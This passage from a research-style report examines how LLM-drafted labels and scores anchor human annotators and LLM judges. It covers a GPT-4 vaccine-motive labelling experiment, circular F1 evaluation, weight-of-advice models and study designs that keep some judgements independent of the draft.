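|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

People working alone therefore rejected most of GPT-4's labels by majority vote, and people who saw them approved more than four in five.

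Majority voting makes the change look larger than it was for individual people. The average number of annotators who gave a suggested label is the sum of the shares with at least one, at least two, and so on up to five:

$$\bar{n} = P_{\geq 1} + P_{\geq 2} + P_{\geq 3} + P_{\geq 4} + P_{\geq 5}$$

Only the last three shares appear in the results, but the first two must lie between $P_{\geq 3}$ and 100%. An unassisted annotator therefore gave between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels on average, and an assisted one between 65% and 78%. If each of five annotators gives a label with a probability of 45%, that label wins a majority vote about 41% of the time, compared with about 90% if the probability is 75%. A 30-point shift in individuals' choices can thus become a shift of nearly 50 points in the final labels.

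The suggestions saved no time, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. People took an average of 54 seconds per New York quotation without suggestions, 78 with a list and 66 with highlights. Part of the increase comes from the extra step of rating the suggestions, which only assisted annotators had to do. Their average rating was 1.24 on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2 (helpful and accurate overall).

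People who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community. Each person answered two hidden test questions that checked whether they had understood the task. About 11.6% of these answers were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions, so the suggestions probably did not cause people to stop reading. But the researchers had chosen test questions on which nearly all earlier annotators agreed, so someone could pass them and still follow the model wherever the answer was doubtful. In one test question, for example, the speaker says that the $100 offered for a vaccination came at a good time, and the matching label is "incentives".

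Beck and colleagues found that people object less when objecting takes more work, but this can't explain why people followed a written list. Ignoring a suggestion took no work, while adopting it meant finding and ticking the right box. People probably followed the list because it drew their attention to labels they would have passed over among 20 boxes, and because few of the suggestions were plainly wrong. The TREC assessors likewise moved towards GPT-4's judgements mainly on "partial support", the vaguest of their three labels.

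### Highlighting the labels and naming the AI

The share of suggested labels that all five annotators gave was highest, at 38%, when the labels were highlighted. Annotators also took 12 seconds less with highlighting than with the list, perhaps because they didn't have to look for each suggested label on the screen. A team that chooses highlighting for convenience may therefore also get more unanimous labels, even if its annotators don't read the quotations any better.

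Telling people that the suggestions came from AI changed very little. They took 78.8 seconds per quotation, compared with 78.0 without the disclosure, and rated the suggestions about equally helpful. A majority approved between 81% and 87% of GPT-4's suggestions in all three displays, so disclosure changed that share by at most six points.

This partly answers a question left open by the experiment in which translators edited error marks of unknown origin. At least among crowdworkers, knowing that a suggestion comes from AI doesn't seem to weaken its influence much. The test was mild, though, because some people who saw only "Suggested tags" probably guessed that a model had written them. The instructions in every assisted condition also invited people to use the suggestions, which may have mattered more than the word "AI".

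Several projects instead withheld information from annotators. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, showed people the model's answer only after they had given their own. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), an adjudicator settled disagreements between a person and a model. The adjudicator saw the two labels in random order and did not know which was the model's. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement among models to choose difficult cases for expert review, but hid the models' predictions from the experts.

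### How a rare motive became common

New York's health department might want to know what motivated people to get vaccinated, and three of the labels cover personal motives. In the unassisted data, the wish to avoid the virus was the most common with 21 quotations, followed by getting back to normal with 16 and "basing decisions on data" (considering research or evidence) with 4. Among annotators who had seen GPT-4's list, "basing decisions on data" rose to 19 quotations and tied for second place.

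Both datasets contain the same 200 quotations, and at least three people approved every label in each. A report based on the first would hardly mention data as a motive, while one based on the second would make it a major motive. Schroeder and colleagues picked this example from 20 labels, so it is probably one of the largest shifts, but it's hard to explain a rise from 4 to 19 by a change of annotators alone.

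One can work out roughly what happened from the published scores. The researchers measured the model's performance with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's labels that people also gave, and recall is the share of people's labels that the model also gave. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{labels both gave}}{\text{labels by model} + \text{labels by people}}$$

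It is 1 if the model and the people labelled exactly the same quotations and 0 if they had none in common.

For "basing decisions on data", GPT-4's F1 was 0.36 against the unassisted labels and 0.81 against the assisted ones. If both scores cover the same quotations, only one set of whole numbers fits these values and the counts of 4 and 19. GPT-4 must have suggested the label 18 times:

$$\frac{2 \times 4}{18 + 4} \approx 0.36 \qquad\qquad \frac{2 \times 15}{18 + 19} \approx 0.81$$

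(An appendix table appears to give 12 as GPT-4's count. But 12 suggestions and 19 final labels can't produce an F1 above 0.77, so the 12 may be Llama's count.)

GPT-4 suggested the label for 18 quotations, including all four that a majority of unassisted people had given it. Reviewers approved 15 of the 18 suggestions, at least 11 of which were for quotations that the unassisted majority had not given the label. They also gave the label to four quotations for which GPT-4 had not suggested it. Seeing the label suggested for other quotations may have made reviewers more willing to use it, or another group of five might have labelled those four differently from the unassisted group anyway.

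### Scoring GPT-4 against labels it helped to make

GPT-4's F1 more than doubled because people changed their labels, while its 18 suggestions stayed the same in both comparisons. Averaged over all 20 New York labels, its F1 rose from 0.47 against unassisted labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers used labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

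The evaluation is circular. A team that wants to know how well a model labels quotations, and saves money by having people review the model's labels instead of starting afresh, has let the model influence the answer key. The size of the effect varies a great deal between labels:

| GPT-4's F1 | Against unassisted labels | Against labels shaped by its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
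| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Not wanting to get the virus | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Vaccine mistrust or scepticism | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The two largest increases among the 20 labels were for health education and trust, where GPT-4 had agreed very little with unassisted people and one might have hoped people would resist its suggestions most. But the score for reflections on the conversation, the lowest of all at 0.13, rose only to 0.40, and the score for unmet community needs rose by just 0.10. The small rise for unmet needs could be because GPT-4 often failed to suggest that label, so people had to add it themselves. A circular evaluation may therefore hide a model's unnecessary labels better than its omissions.

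The 0.79 average is almost certainly higher than the model's true score. The 0.47 average may be too low, because the unassisted labels contain slips and omissions, and the model loses points whenever it is right and the crowd is wrong. As with the TREC labels, interpreting these averages also requires knowing how well two unassisted groups match each other.

### The same problem with grammar labels

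Annotators were correcting programs' labels long before LLMs existed. In 1993, the Penn Treebank project, which built a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, compared this method with labelling from scratch. Annotators agreed on the class of 92.8% of words when labelling from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's output. Correcting was also faster and seemed to give better labels, and many later projects adopted it.

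In 2016, Berzak and colleagues had students correct the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG, and showed that the choice of which parser supplies the draft can decide which one wins a comparison. The two were practically tied when scored against labels that a person had drafted. Turbo led by 4.3 percentage points when scored against the corrected version of its own output, and RBG led by 3.5 when scored against the corrected version of its own.

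Using one program for the draft and evaluating only others reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each parser also scored two to three points higher on the other parser's corrected output than on the human-based labels. Some of that gain may come from human errors that the other parser's draft prevented, and some from mistakes that both parsers make. LLMs could share even more mistakes. On the New York quotations, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other at an average F1 of 0.62, well above either model's agreement with unassisted people. Llama would therefore probably score higher against an answer key people made by reviewing GPT-4's labels than against one they made unassisted.

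### Whose view the draft carries

When a draft pulls five people towards one reading, that reading may be the majority group's, and other groups' views may be lost. Brown and colleagues looked for this bias in how GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts as toxic, offensive or polite. They compared the models' labels with those of individual annotators whose gender, education and, in most datasets, race they knew.

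Brown and colleagues found that the models did not consistently agree more with one group of annotators than another. The models agreed somewhat more often with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-white annotators in one of the datasets on toxicity. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group rather than another were between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the annotators predicted whether a model would agree with any of them much better than the annotators' group did. They conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern.

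This is reassuring about demographic bias, but a model can agree equally often with every group and still give an interpretation that few people in any group would choose. The match between GPT-4 and Llama is consistent with this. On vaccination and community support, the draft may reflect an interpretation common to LLMs more than the view of any particular social group.

The draft also gives a single answer to texts on which people, including experts, would be most divided. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts, trained non-experts, crowdworkers and LLMs. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where several LLMs agreed, but only 60% on texts where the LLMs disagreed. A reviewer who sees only one model's suggestion can't tell when another model would have suggested something else. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing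 alternative ideas or the model's confidence, though they did not test either.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) instead directs human labelling towards the demographic groups whose labels the LLM reproduces poorly. For the New York conversations, the missing perspective may be more local. The crowdworkers lived in the United States or Britain and needed only some college education and English as a first language. Community workers in New York wrote the codebook and had used it to label quotations themselves. Comparing the assisted and unassisted labels with theirs would show which set is closer to what the people who needed the analysis intended.

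### Might the model apply the codebook better?

One could argue that the reviewers were right to follow the suggestions. Ticking every relevant box out of 20 is tedious, and a model given the full definitions may detect a passing mention of research that a crowdworker overlooks. On this view, most of the 15 extra quotations about data were correctly labelled.

Some evidence supports this. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, had models and outsourced workers analyse Spanish news articles, and the models reproduced experts' labels more accurately, especially where a task needed a deep understanding of context. *WhoSaidIt* found that the labels of people doing large batches of routine work were mostly correct, but that they often caught only about half of what they should have labelled. For example, they missed that the speaker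 of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was probably a vegetarian. (The texts were ones on which people and models had disagreed, so the human omissions look more common than they would in ordinary data.)

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Three trained researchers and five models labelled teachers' messages to an AI system using a codebook of 72 labels. The average overlap was 0.52 between researchers, but only 0.30 between researchers and models. An education expert who had taken no part in the labelling then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a clear preference, the expert chose the person's labels only slightly more often than the model's (51.5%).

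The models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its comparisons with people, while GPT-4o won 39.8% and ranked below all three researchers. The GPT-4 version that made suggestions for the New York quotations is older than GPT-4o. The reply is therefore more plausible for a team using a strong model today than for the labels in the 2025 experiment. However, Liu and colleagues compared the models with trained researchers, who are harder to beat than crowdworkers.

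Whether the expert agreed with the models or the researchers also depended on the label. When only one side had used the label for inquiry and deep questions, the expert endorsed 65% of the models' uses and 23% of the researchers'. For tiered scaffolding, which means adapting support to students at different levels, the expert endorsed 27% of the models' uses and 86% of the researchers'. Models overused labels that required them to infer a teacher's unstated purpose. Labelling vaccine motives may also require inference, since a speaker may cite a study outright or merely sound well informed. Liu and colleagues note that they had only one expert, and that another might have preferred the researchers' stricter use of some labels.

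*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends checking for every new task whether an LLM really does better than trained non-experts. This check needs labels that the model did not influence, which rules out labels made by reviewing its suggestions. Someone would have to read the disputed New York quotations without knowing which labels came from which condition. The data could also support an easier test, because one group reviewed GPT-4's suggestions and another reviewed Llama's. If both groups corrected the suggestions towards the right answers, their final labels should agree with each other clearly more than the two models' suggestions did.

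### Experts and repeat annotators

Schroeder and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence and that specialists might resist more. An earlier study they cite, by Choi and colleagues (2024), gives a reason to doubt that specialists would. Analysts in that study listed the topics in a set of documents, and those who had seen an LLM's list ended up with different topics from those who had not. The LLM's list therefore affected the categories themselves, before anyone had labelled a text.

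In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. On average, they moved 51% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. This figure measures the AI's influence but not whether it did harm, because moving about halfway can be sensible when both estimates contain errors.

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied experts who record details of events from news reports. The experts adopted an AI's extracted details 60% of the time and worked 25% faster. The crowdworkers had a higher acceptance rate but saved no time. However, details in a news report are easier to check than motives, so the difference may have as much to do with the task as with expertise.

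*Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes researchers who resisted the model's suggestions more. They used an AI tool to help develop themes from teachers' accounts of their work, and they rewrote, replaced and deleted its labels. One rejected "Professional (dis)engagement" because the teacher was still committed to the job, and restored emotional content that the AI's reasons had toned down. The researchers knew the material and expected to defend their interpretation, unlike a crowdworker who labels 20 quotations and leaves. Still, their edits show only where they disagreed with the tool, and they may also have accepted themes they would never have thought of alone.

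*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the MIT experiment, with the same annotators in both conditions. The annotators labelled social media comments about the housing market for how concerned the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. They labelled one set of comments alone and then corrected an LLM's labels on another. Agreement was much higher when they corrected the LLM's labels, and they used the labels in different proportions and combinations.

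Francis and colleagues describe the outcome as an "erosion of human subjectivity". The same people annotated both sets, so the change can't be due to a more compliant group. The sets contained different comments, but the LLM's own labels showed no similar shift between them, so the comments probably weren't the cause. Practice may have contributed, because the assisted round always came second.

A small study of video labelling suggests otherwise. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 people mark where events begin and end and label them as, for example, normal or abnormal. With a draft from an image-recognition model, they worked 23% faster and more consistently, with no large shift away from the human consensus. The researchers think the draft mainly standardised where people placed the boundaries, and a half-second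 difference in when an event starts matters to few people. But if the draft had only removed random errors around the consensus, the annotators should have moved closer to it, and they didn't. With only 18 people, a modest shift in either direction would be easy to miss.

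## Why higher agreement does not settle the question, and which study designs can

Francis and colleagues concluded that drafts had eroded subjectivity, and Gutiérrez and colleagues that they had mostly standardised boundaries, but neither team could have established this from agreement figures alone. A shared draft raises agreement whether it corrects reviewers' slips, overrides their opinions or misleads them all in the same way, as a small calculation shows.

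### A reviewed score as a weighted average

Suppose a reviewer's final score is a weighted average of the score she would have given alone and the draft score:

$$R_{ij} = (1-w)\,S_{ij} + w\,D_i$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s final score for item $i$, $S_{ij}$ is the score she would have given without the draft, $D_i$ is the draft score, and $w$ is the weight she gives the draft, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she copies it). If the reviewer at the shop would have given the refund answer a 2, the draft score is 4 and $w$ is 0.5, her final score is 3. This is only an illustration, and real reviewers often behave differently.

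Her own score is $S_{ij} = q_i + e_{ij}$, where $q_i$ is the average that a very large unassisted panel would give and $e_{ij}$ is her departure from it. Two reviewers who see the same draft differ by

$$R_{i1} - R_{i2} = (1-w)(e_{i1} - e_{i2})$$

The draft cancels out, and the variance of the difference is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$. When $w$ is 0.5, the typical difference halves and its variance falls to a quarter. This happens whether the reviewers differed because one skipped a sentence or because they disagree about how much a missing deadline matters. A draft would remove noise and leave differences of opinion intact only if reviewers gave it more weight when they had made a mistake than when they held a different view.

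Now let $q$, $e$ and $D$ each have a variance of 1, keep $w$ at 0.5, and measure agreement as the correlation between two reviewers' scores. Without a draft, they share half of their variance, so agreement is 0.50. If the draft is completely unrelated to the items' quality, agreement becomes

$$\frac{(1-w)^2 + w^2}{2(1-w)^2 + w^2} = \frac{0.25 + 0.25}{0.5 + 0.25} \approx 0.67$$

A perfect draft, one that always equals $q$, raises it to $1/1.25 = 0.80$.

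| Correlation | No draft | Unrelated draft | Perfect draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two reviewers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Between one reviewer and $q$ | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Between a large panel's average and $q$ | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

So a worthless draft raises agreement by a third while making each reviewer's scores less accurate. Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve this, because averaging cancels their individual deviations but not the draft's influence on every score. Something similar happened with real people in an experiment by Fügener and colleagues, cited in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). Algorithmic advice made people's answers too alike. The group lost knowledge that only some of its members had, and its combined answers got worse.

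Most real drafts fall between worthless and perfect. With these numbers, agreement rises as long as the draft's correlation with $q$ is above −0.5, but individual scores become more accurate only if the correlation is above about 0.37. A good LLM evaluator may well exceed 0.37, but a rise in agreement doesn't show that it did, because agreement also rises at correlations between −0.5 and 0.37.

### How people really use a draft

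Psychologists measure $w$, the weight of advice, by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and asking again. The weight is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that people move. In an example from Himmelstein (2022), someone first says 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155, so the weight is $5/13 \approx 0.38$.

A weight of 0.5 is on the high side but realistic. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave an enterprise AI a weight of 0.65 and a personal AI 0.55, though both estimates have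 wide margins of error. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave the AI a weight of 0.41 when they could take their time and 0.48 when they had ten seconds per image.

These averages hide differences between individuals. Himmelstein, following earlier work by Soll and Larrick, describes three peaks in the data: people who ignore the advice, people who adopt it whole, and people who compromise. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) accordingly proposes that people first decide whether to change their answer, and then by how much. Participants changed their answers at different rates for AI and human advice, but those who did change them behaved much the same with either.

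All-or-nothing reviewing changes the results of the calculation. Suppose each reviewer keeps half of the drafts whole and gives her own score to the other half. If the drafts are worthless and the two reviewers choose independently which to keep, agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If they keep the same drafts, perhaps because the same ones look plausible to both, it rises to 0.67. If the drafts are perfect, agreement also rises to 0.67, however the reviewers choose. A team that sees agreement rise to 0.67 therefore cannot tell from that figure whether its evaluator is perfect or worthless.

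For labels, where compromise is often impossible, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a more suitable formula. Let $p_H$ be the reviewer's accuracy alone and $p_{AI}$ the AI's. The hit rate $HR$ is how often she accepts the AI's answer when it is right and she was wrong, and the false-alarm rate $FAR$ is how often she accepts it when it is wrong and she was right. Her accuracy with advice is then

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-FAR) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,HR$$

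Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 70% of the time. If she defers to the AI in half of their disagreements regardless of who is right, her accuracy drops to 75%. If she accepts 80% of the AI's good corrections and 20% of its bad ones, her accuracy rises to about 86%. An edit rate doesn't show which disagreements she deferred in. To measure how often she accepts good and bad corrections, a researcher needs to know what she would have answered alone.

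### Judging first and seeing the draft second

The most direct way to find out is to ask the annotator for her judgement before she sees the draft. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that recording this first judgement also provides a benchmark, which is the best accuracy achievable by combining the human's and the AI's information. Researchers can then tell how much of the possible benefit people obtained.

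In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images alone and, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. With the AI, their average error without time pressure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. In practice, though, it often matters whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, the minimum for a certain genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, experts switched from their own first answer on that threshold to the AI's. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Comparing each expert's judgements with and without the AI reveals these switches, which neither the average error nor an agreement figure would have shown.

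Some of those 67 changes might have happened without the AI, since people's estimates also vary from one fortnight to the next. Another group that judged twice without it would have shown how many.

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's assessment measures their unaided judgement, but it may not protect their final answer from the AI's errors. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had committed to an answer beforehand. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, however, 49 of the 74 people who judged the misleading case unaided got it right, but only 32 of the 74 gave the right final verdict after seeing the wrong AI assessment. At least 17 people had therefore abandoned a correct answer. The group's final accuracy of 43% was not significantly better than the 34% of those who had seen the assessment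 first, and in the larger second experiment the two groups were almost level. A project that wants the benefit of first judgements should probably keep them in the data instead of replacing them with the later answers.

Judging first can also make people too stubborn. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who decide before seeing an AI's advice make less use of it, even when the AI is more accurate than they are.

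Yaniv et al. (2012) argue that people who already hold an opinion give other people's opinions less weight. A value of $w$ measured when reviewers judge first is therefore likely to be too low for a workflow in which they see the draft first. To correct for this, a study can randomly assign some reviewers to judge first and others to start from the draft, using the same items for both groups.

### Asking the same person twice

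A single first judgement shows that a reviewer differed from the draft, but not whether she would differ again. Repeat judgements can separate the two parts of $e$. Write it as $s + n$, with $s$ for her stable view of the item and $n$ for noise, and call their variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$. Without drafts, her correlation with herself and her correlation with another person are

$$\rho_{\text{self}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2} \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{other}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

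The share of variance due to subjectivity is the correlation between a person's own repeated ratings, $\rho_{\text{self}}$, minus the correlation between different people's ratings. The share due to noise is $1 - \rho_{\text{self}}$. If people correlate at 0.75 with themselves and 0.50 with others, subjectivity and noise each account for a quarter of the variance.

Doing this both with and without drafts would come close to answering the report's main question. If drafts only help reviewers catch slips, $\sigma_n^2$ should fall and $\sigma_s^2$ should stay the same. If reviewers blend their score with the draft, both should fall by the same factor. This comparison needs the variances themselves rather than their shares of the total, because a draft also changes the total. The translators who started from GPT-4's error marks repeated some of their work, but without assistance they agreed with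 themselves less than with each other. The formula then gives a negative value for subjectivity, so the sample was evidently too small or too uneven for this purpose.

The estimate will overstate a reviewer's consistency if she remembers her first score or sees the same draft again, and understate it if she changes her mind for good reasons. Shankar and colleagues (2024), cited in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, found that people refine their criteria as they grade, which the calculation would count as noise. Asking people whether they still stand by their earlier reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, helps to distinguish a corrected mistake from a changed standard.

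### Giving reviewers different drafts

A team can measure a draft's pull without asking anyone to judge first. Suppose half of the reviewers, chosen at random, see a draft score of 4 for the refund answer, and the other half see a 2. If the first half give it 3.4 on average and the second half 2.6, the weight is

$$w = \frac{3.4 - 2.6}{4 - 2} = 0.4$$

Because drafts were assigned at random, the groups should differ only in which draft they saw. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) used real differences between models in an experiment on pension portfolios. Two general-purpose models received identical information but gave materially different advice, and a substantial part of that difference carried over into people's choices. Most participants moved in the recommended direction but did not follow the advice fully. A short rationale did not reliably change how far they moved.

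Giving reviewers different drafts also shows how much of their agreement comes from sharing a draft. In the weighted-average example, agreement is 0.67 when two reviewers see the same worthless draft. It falls to 0.33 when each sees a different worthless draft, which is lower than with no draft. With perfect drafts, agreement is 0.80 either way, because two perfect drafts are identical. A large gap between same-draft and different-draft pairs therefore means that some of the agreement comes from something specific to the shared draft.

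The Google researchers behind *MQM Re-Annotation* could not make this comparison, because no two experts had edited the same machine's marks.

The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models make, because these shift all annotators' scores in the same direction. A researcher can avoid this problem by randomly raising or lowering the draft score on a few test items. This would measure how much an ordinary-looking score influences annotators, whereas the planted errors in the translation experiment tested whether people noticed a fault.

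### Keeping some items free of drafts

Most projects can't ask people to annotate every item twice, but they can send a random sample to people who never see the model's draft. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* shows why this comparison is useful. Participants classified images by the proportions of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one type of image. People with the AI misclassified 32–35% of these images, while people without it misclassified only 4%, so the difficulty of the images doesn't explain most of the errors.

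An unassisted sample also provides a fair standard for scoring a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used one to show that the rise in GPT-4's F1 was circular. Such a sample also shows how drafts change the overall mix of labels, which is often what the client will act on, though not how they affect any one reviewer. If several people judge each item, it also shows how much they disagree when they haven't seen a draft.

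In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked DeepSeek-V3's labels for emotions and other qualities in 40 Polish texts. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70–80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the annotators went back to correcting the model's labels for another 160 texts.

The decision makes sense on cost, and a small drop is more reassuring than a large one. But two conditions can have similar agreement and quite different labels, as the New York quotations showed, and the team did not report whether the labels had changed. In the resulting data, the model matched each annotator slightly better than the annotators matched each other (0.82 and 0.80 versus 0.79 on a measure of overlap). That might be because the model is good at the task or because both annotators began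 with its labels.

A sample of 40 texts is also small for this purpose. Even with 100 independent items in each condition, a rise in agreement from 60% to 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28 points. It is safer to have separate people label the unassisted items. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) considers the possibility that people follow recommendations more when a larger share of their cases comes with one. If so, a reviewer who sees drafts on only some items may behave differently from one who sees a draft every time.

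### Two methods that need independent labels

Once a team has labels from annotators who haven't seen the model's draft, it can ask whether it needs human labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a way to decide this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla label 100 items alone. The researcher leaves out Anna and checks, item by item, whether the LLM or Anna is closer to Ben and Carla. Ties count for both. This gives two shares, $\rho^{f}$ for the LLM and $\rho^{h}$ for Anna, and the LLM beats Anna if a statistical test supports

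$$\rho^{f} > \rho^{h} - \varepsilon$$

Calderon and colleagues set the head start $\varepsilon$ according to the cost of human work, at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. An LLM can therefore beat an expert even if it is somewhat further from the other annotators than she is. The researcher repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the LLM as a replacement if it beats at least half of the annotators. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed with the right prompt.

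The test would be useless if the annotators' labels came from reviewing the LLM's drafts. If all three annotators approved every draft unread, the LLM would tie with each of them on every item and pass.

The test also does not account well for subjectivity. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, the best possible LLM by their measure always gives the majority's answer, so an LLM could get a perfect score while reproducing none of the minority views. They offer a modified version for subjective tasks. They also note that strong disagreement among annotators makes the ordinary test hard to pass, so a team would at least have a sign that something needs attention.

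Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, use independent labels to ask how many of an LLM's errors come from the task's own ambiguity. Two education graduate students labelled 40 items for each of four tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. They worked from the same instructions as the LLM and had taken no part in creating the reference labels. If these annotators depart from the reference on a share $h$ of the items and the LLM on a share $m$, the part of the LLM's errors that counts as ambiguity is

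$$\frac{h}{h+m} \times m$$

and the rest counts as the model's own. With 20% for the people and 30% for the LLM, 12 points are ambiguity and 18 are the model's. The researchers do this sum separately for labels that are one step off on the scale, which are often borderline cases, and for those that are two or more steps off, which suggest a deeper misunderstanding.

Separating mild from serious disagreement is useful, but the formula is rough. It uses only the overall error rates of people and the LLM, and ignores whether they err on the same items. It also counts annotators' slips as ambiguity, although the researchers tried to prevent slips by using small batches and setting no time limit.

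The main evidence offered for the method is that GPT-5 made fewer model-specific errors than GPT-3.5, while errors due to ambiguity changed by less than one point. Much of this pattern follows from the formula used to separate the two kinds of error. If people err on 20% of items and an LLM improves from 40% to 30%, the formula assigns 8.7 of the ten points to model-specific errors. As long as the LLM errs at least as often as people, the formula assigns at least three quarters of any improvement to model-specific errors.

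The annotators' independence matters here too. Suppose they err on 10% of items when working alone and the LLM errs on 30%, so that 7.5 points count as ambiguity. If they instead reviewed the LLM's labels and missed enough mistakes to raise their own error rate to 25%, the figure would be 13.6 points, because the LLM's mistakes would be counted as ambiguity in the task.

### Are unsupported judgements good enough?

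All of these designs rely on people's unassisted judgements, which Dietz doubts deserve so much trust. In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, she calls having an annotator reduce a long answer to one number without help "black-box labeling", because the label is hard to produce and nobody can see afterwards what went into it. Annotators read the criteria differently and overlook relevant information, and their errors don't all cancel out.

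This is a fair criticism of treating one person's first score as the truth, but it has less force when a study measures a draft's influence. Although noisy first judgements make an effect harder to detect, random assignment still keeps the comparison fair. Averaging several people's scores reduces noise but not a bias they share, such as a preference for confident prose.

Her remedy, which her prototype implements, is to have experts list the facts a good answer needs, called nuggets, and have an LLM check which ones each answer contains. In the shop example, "refunds are possible within 30 days" would be a nugget. The tool also marks where an answer covers a nugget already listed, so that experts don't have to reread similar answers. Experts never see a draft score, so they can't be anchored by one, and if two of them disagree, their lists show which facts they disagree about.

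That last feature is an advantage over comparing a 2 with a 4. However, a machine still does the matching, so someone has to check it, and GPT-4.1 matched more generously than the assessors at TREC 2025. The method also suits refund questions much better than stories, since nobody can list in advance what would make a story creative.

### Why a second model is not a neutral reviewer

If a team short of annotators has another LLM review the first one's scores, those scores may influence the second LLM too. Kapetanovic and colleagues found in an August 2026 study that earlier scores influence LLM evaluators. They had eight models, all released in 2024 or 2025, score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also contained an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from the scores below the pass mark of 4.

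Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for two of the Llama models. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. (The attempt number may have contributed, since the researchers did not test the earlier score without it.)

The effect of an earlier score doesn't always resemble a weighted average. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. A person who averaged her own score with the earlier one would lower hers much more after seeing the 1.0.

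Telling the model to disregard the earlier score didn't reliably help. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the drop was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with that warning and 0.63 when the model had to reason step by step. But on an industry task with labels instead of scores, the same warning removed the average loss of accuracy. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt where possible.

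An earlier score can also change the reasons a model gives. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) had LLMs review 98 health research papers on a scale from 1 to 4, with and without a score to guide them. When the researchers supplied each of the four scores in turn, the model's final score matched the supplied one in 32% of cases. A model that ignored the guidance would match it in 25%, so there was little outright copying. Yet supplying the human experts' score raised the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, from 64% to 84%.

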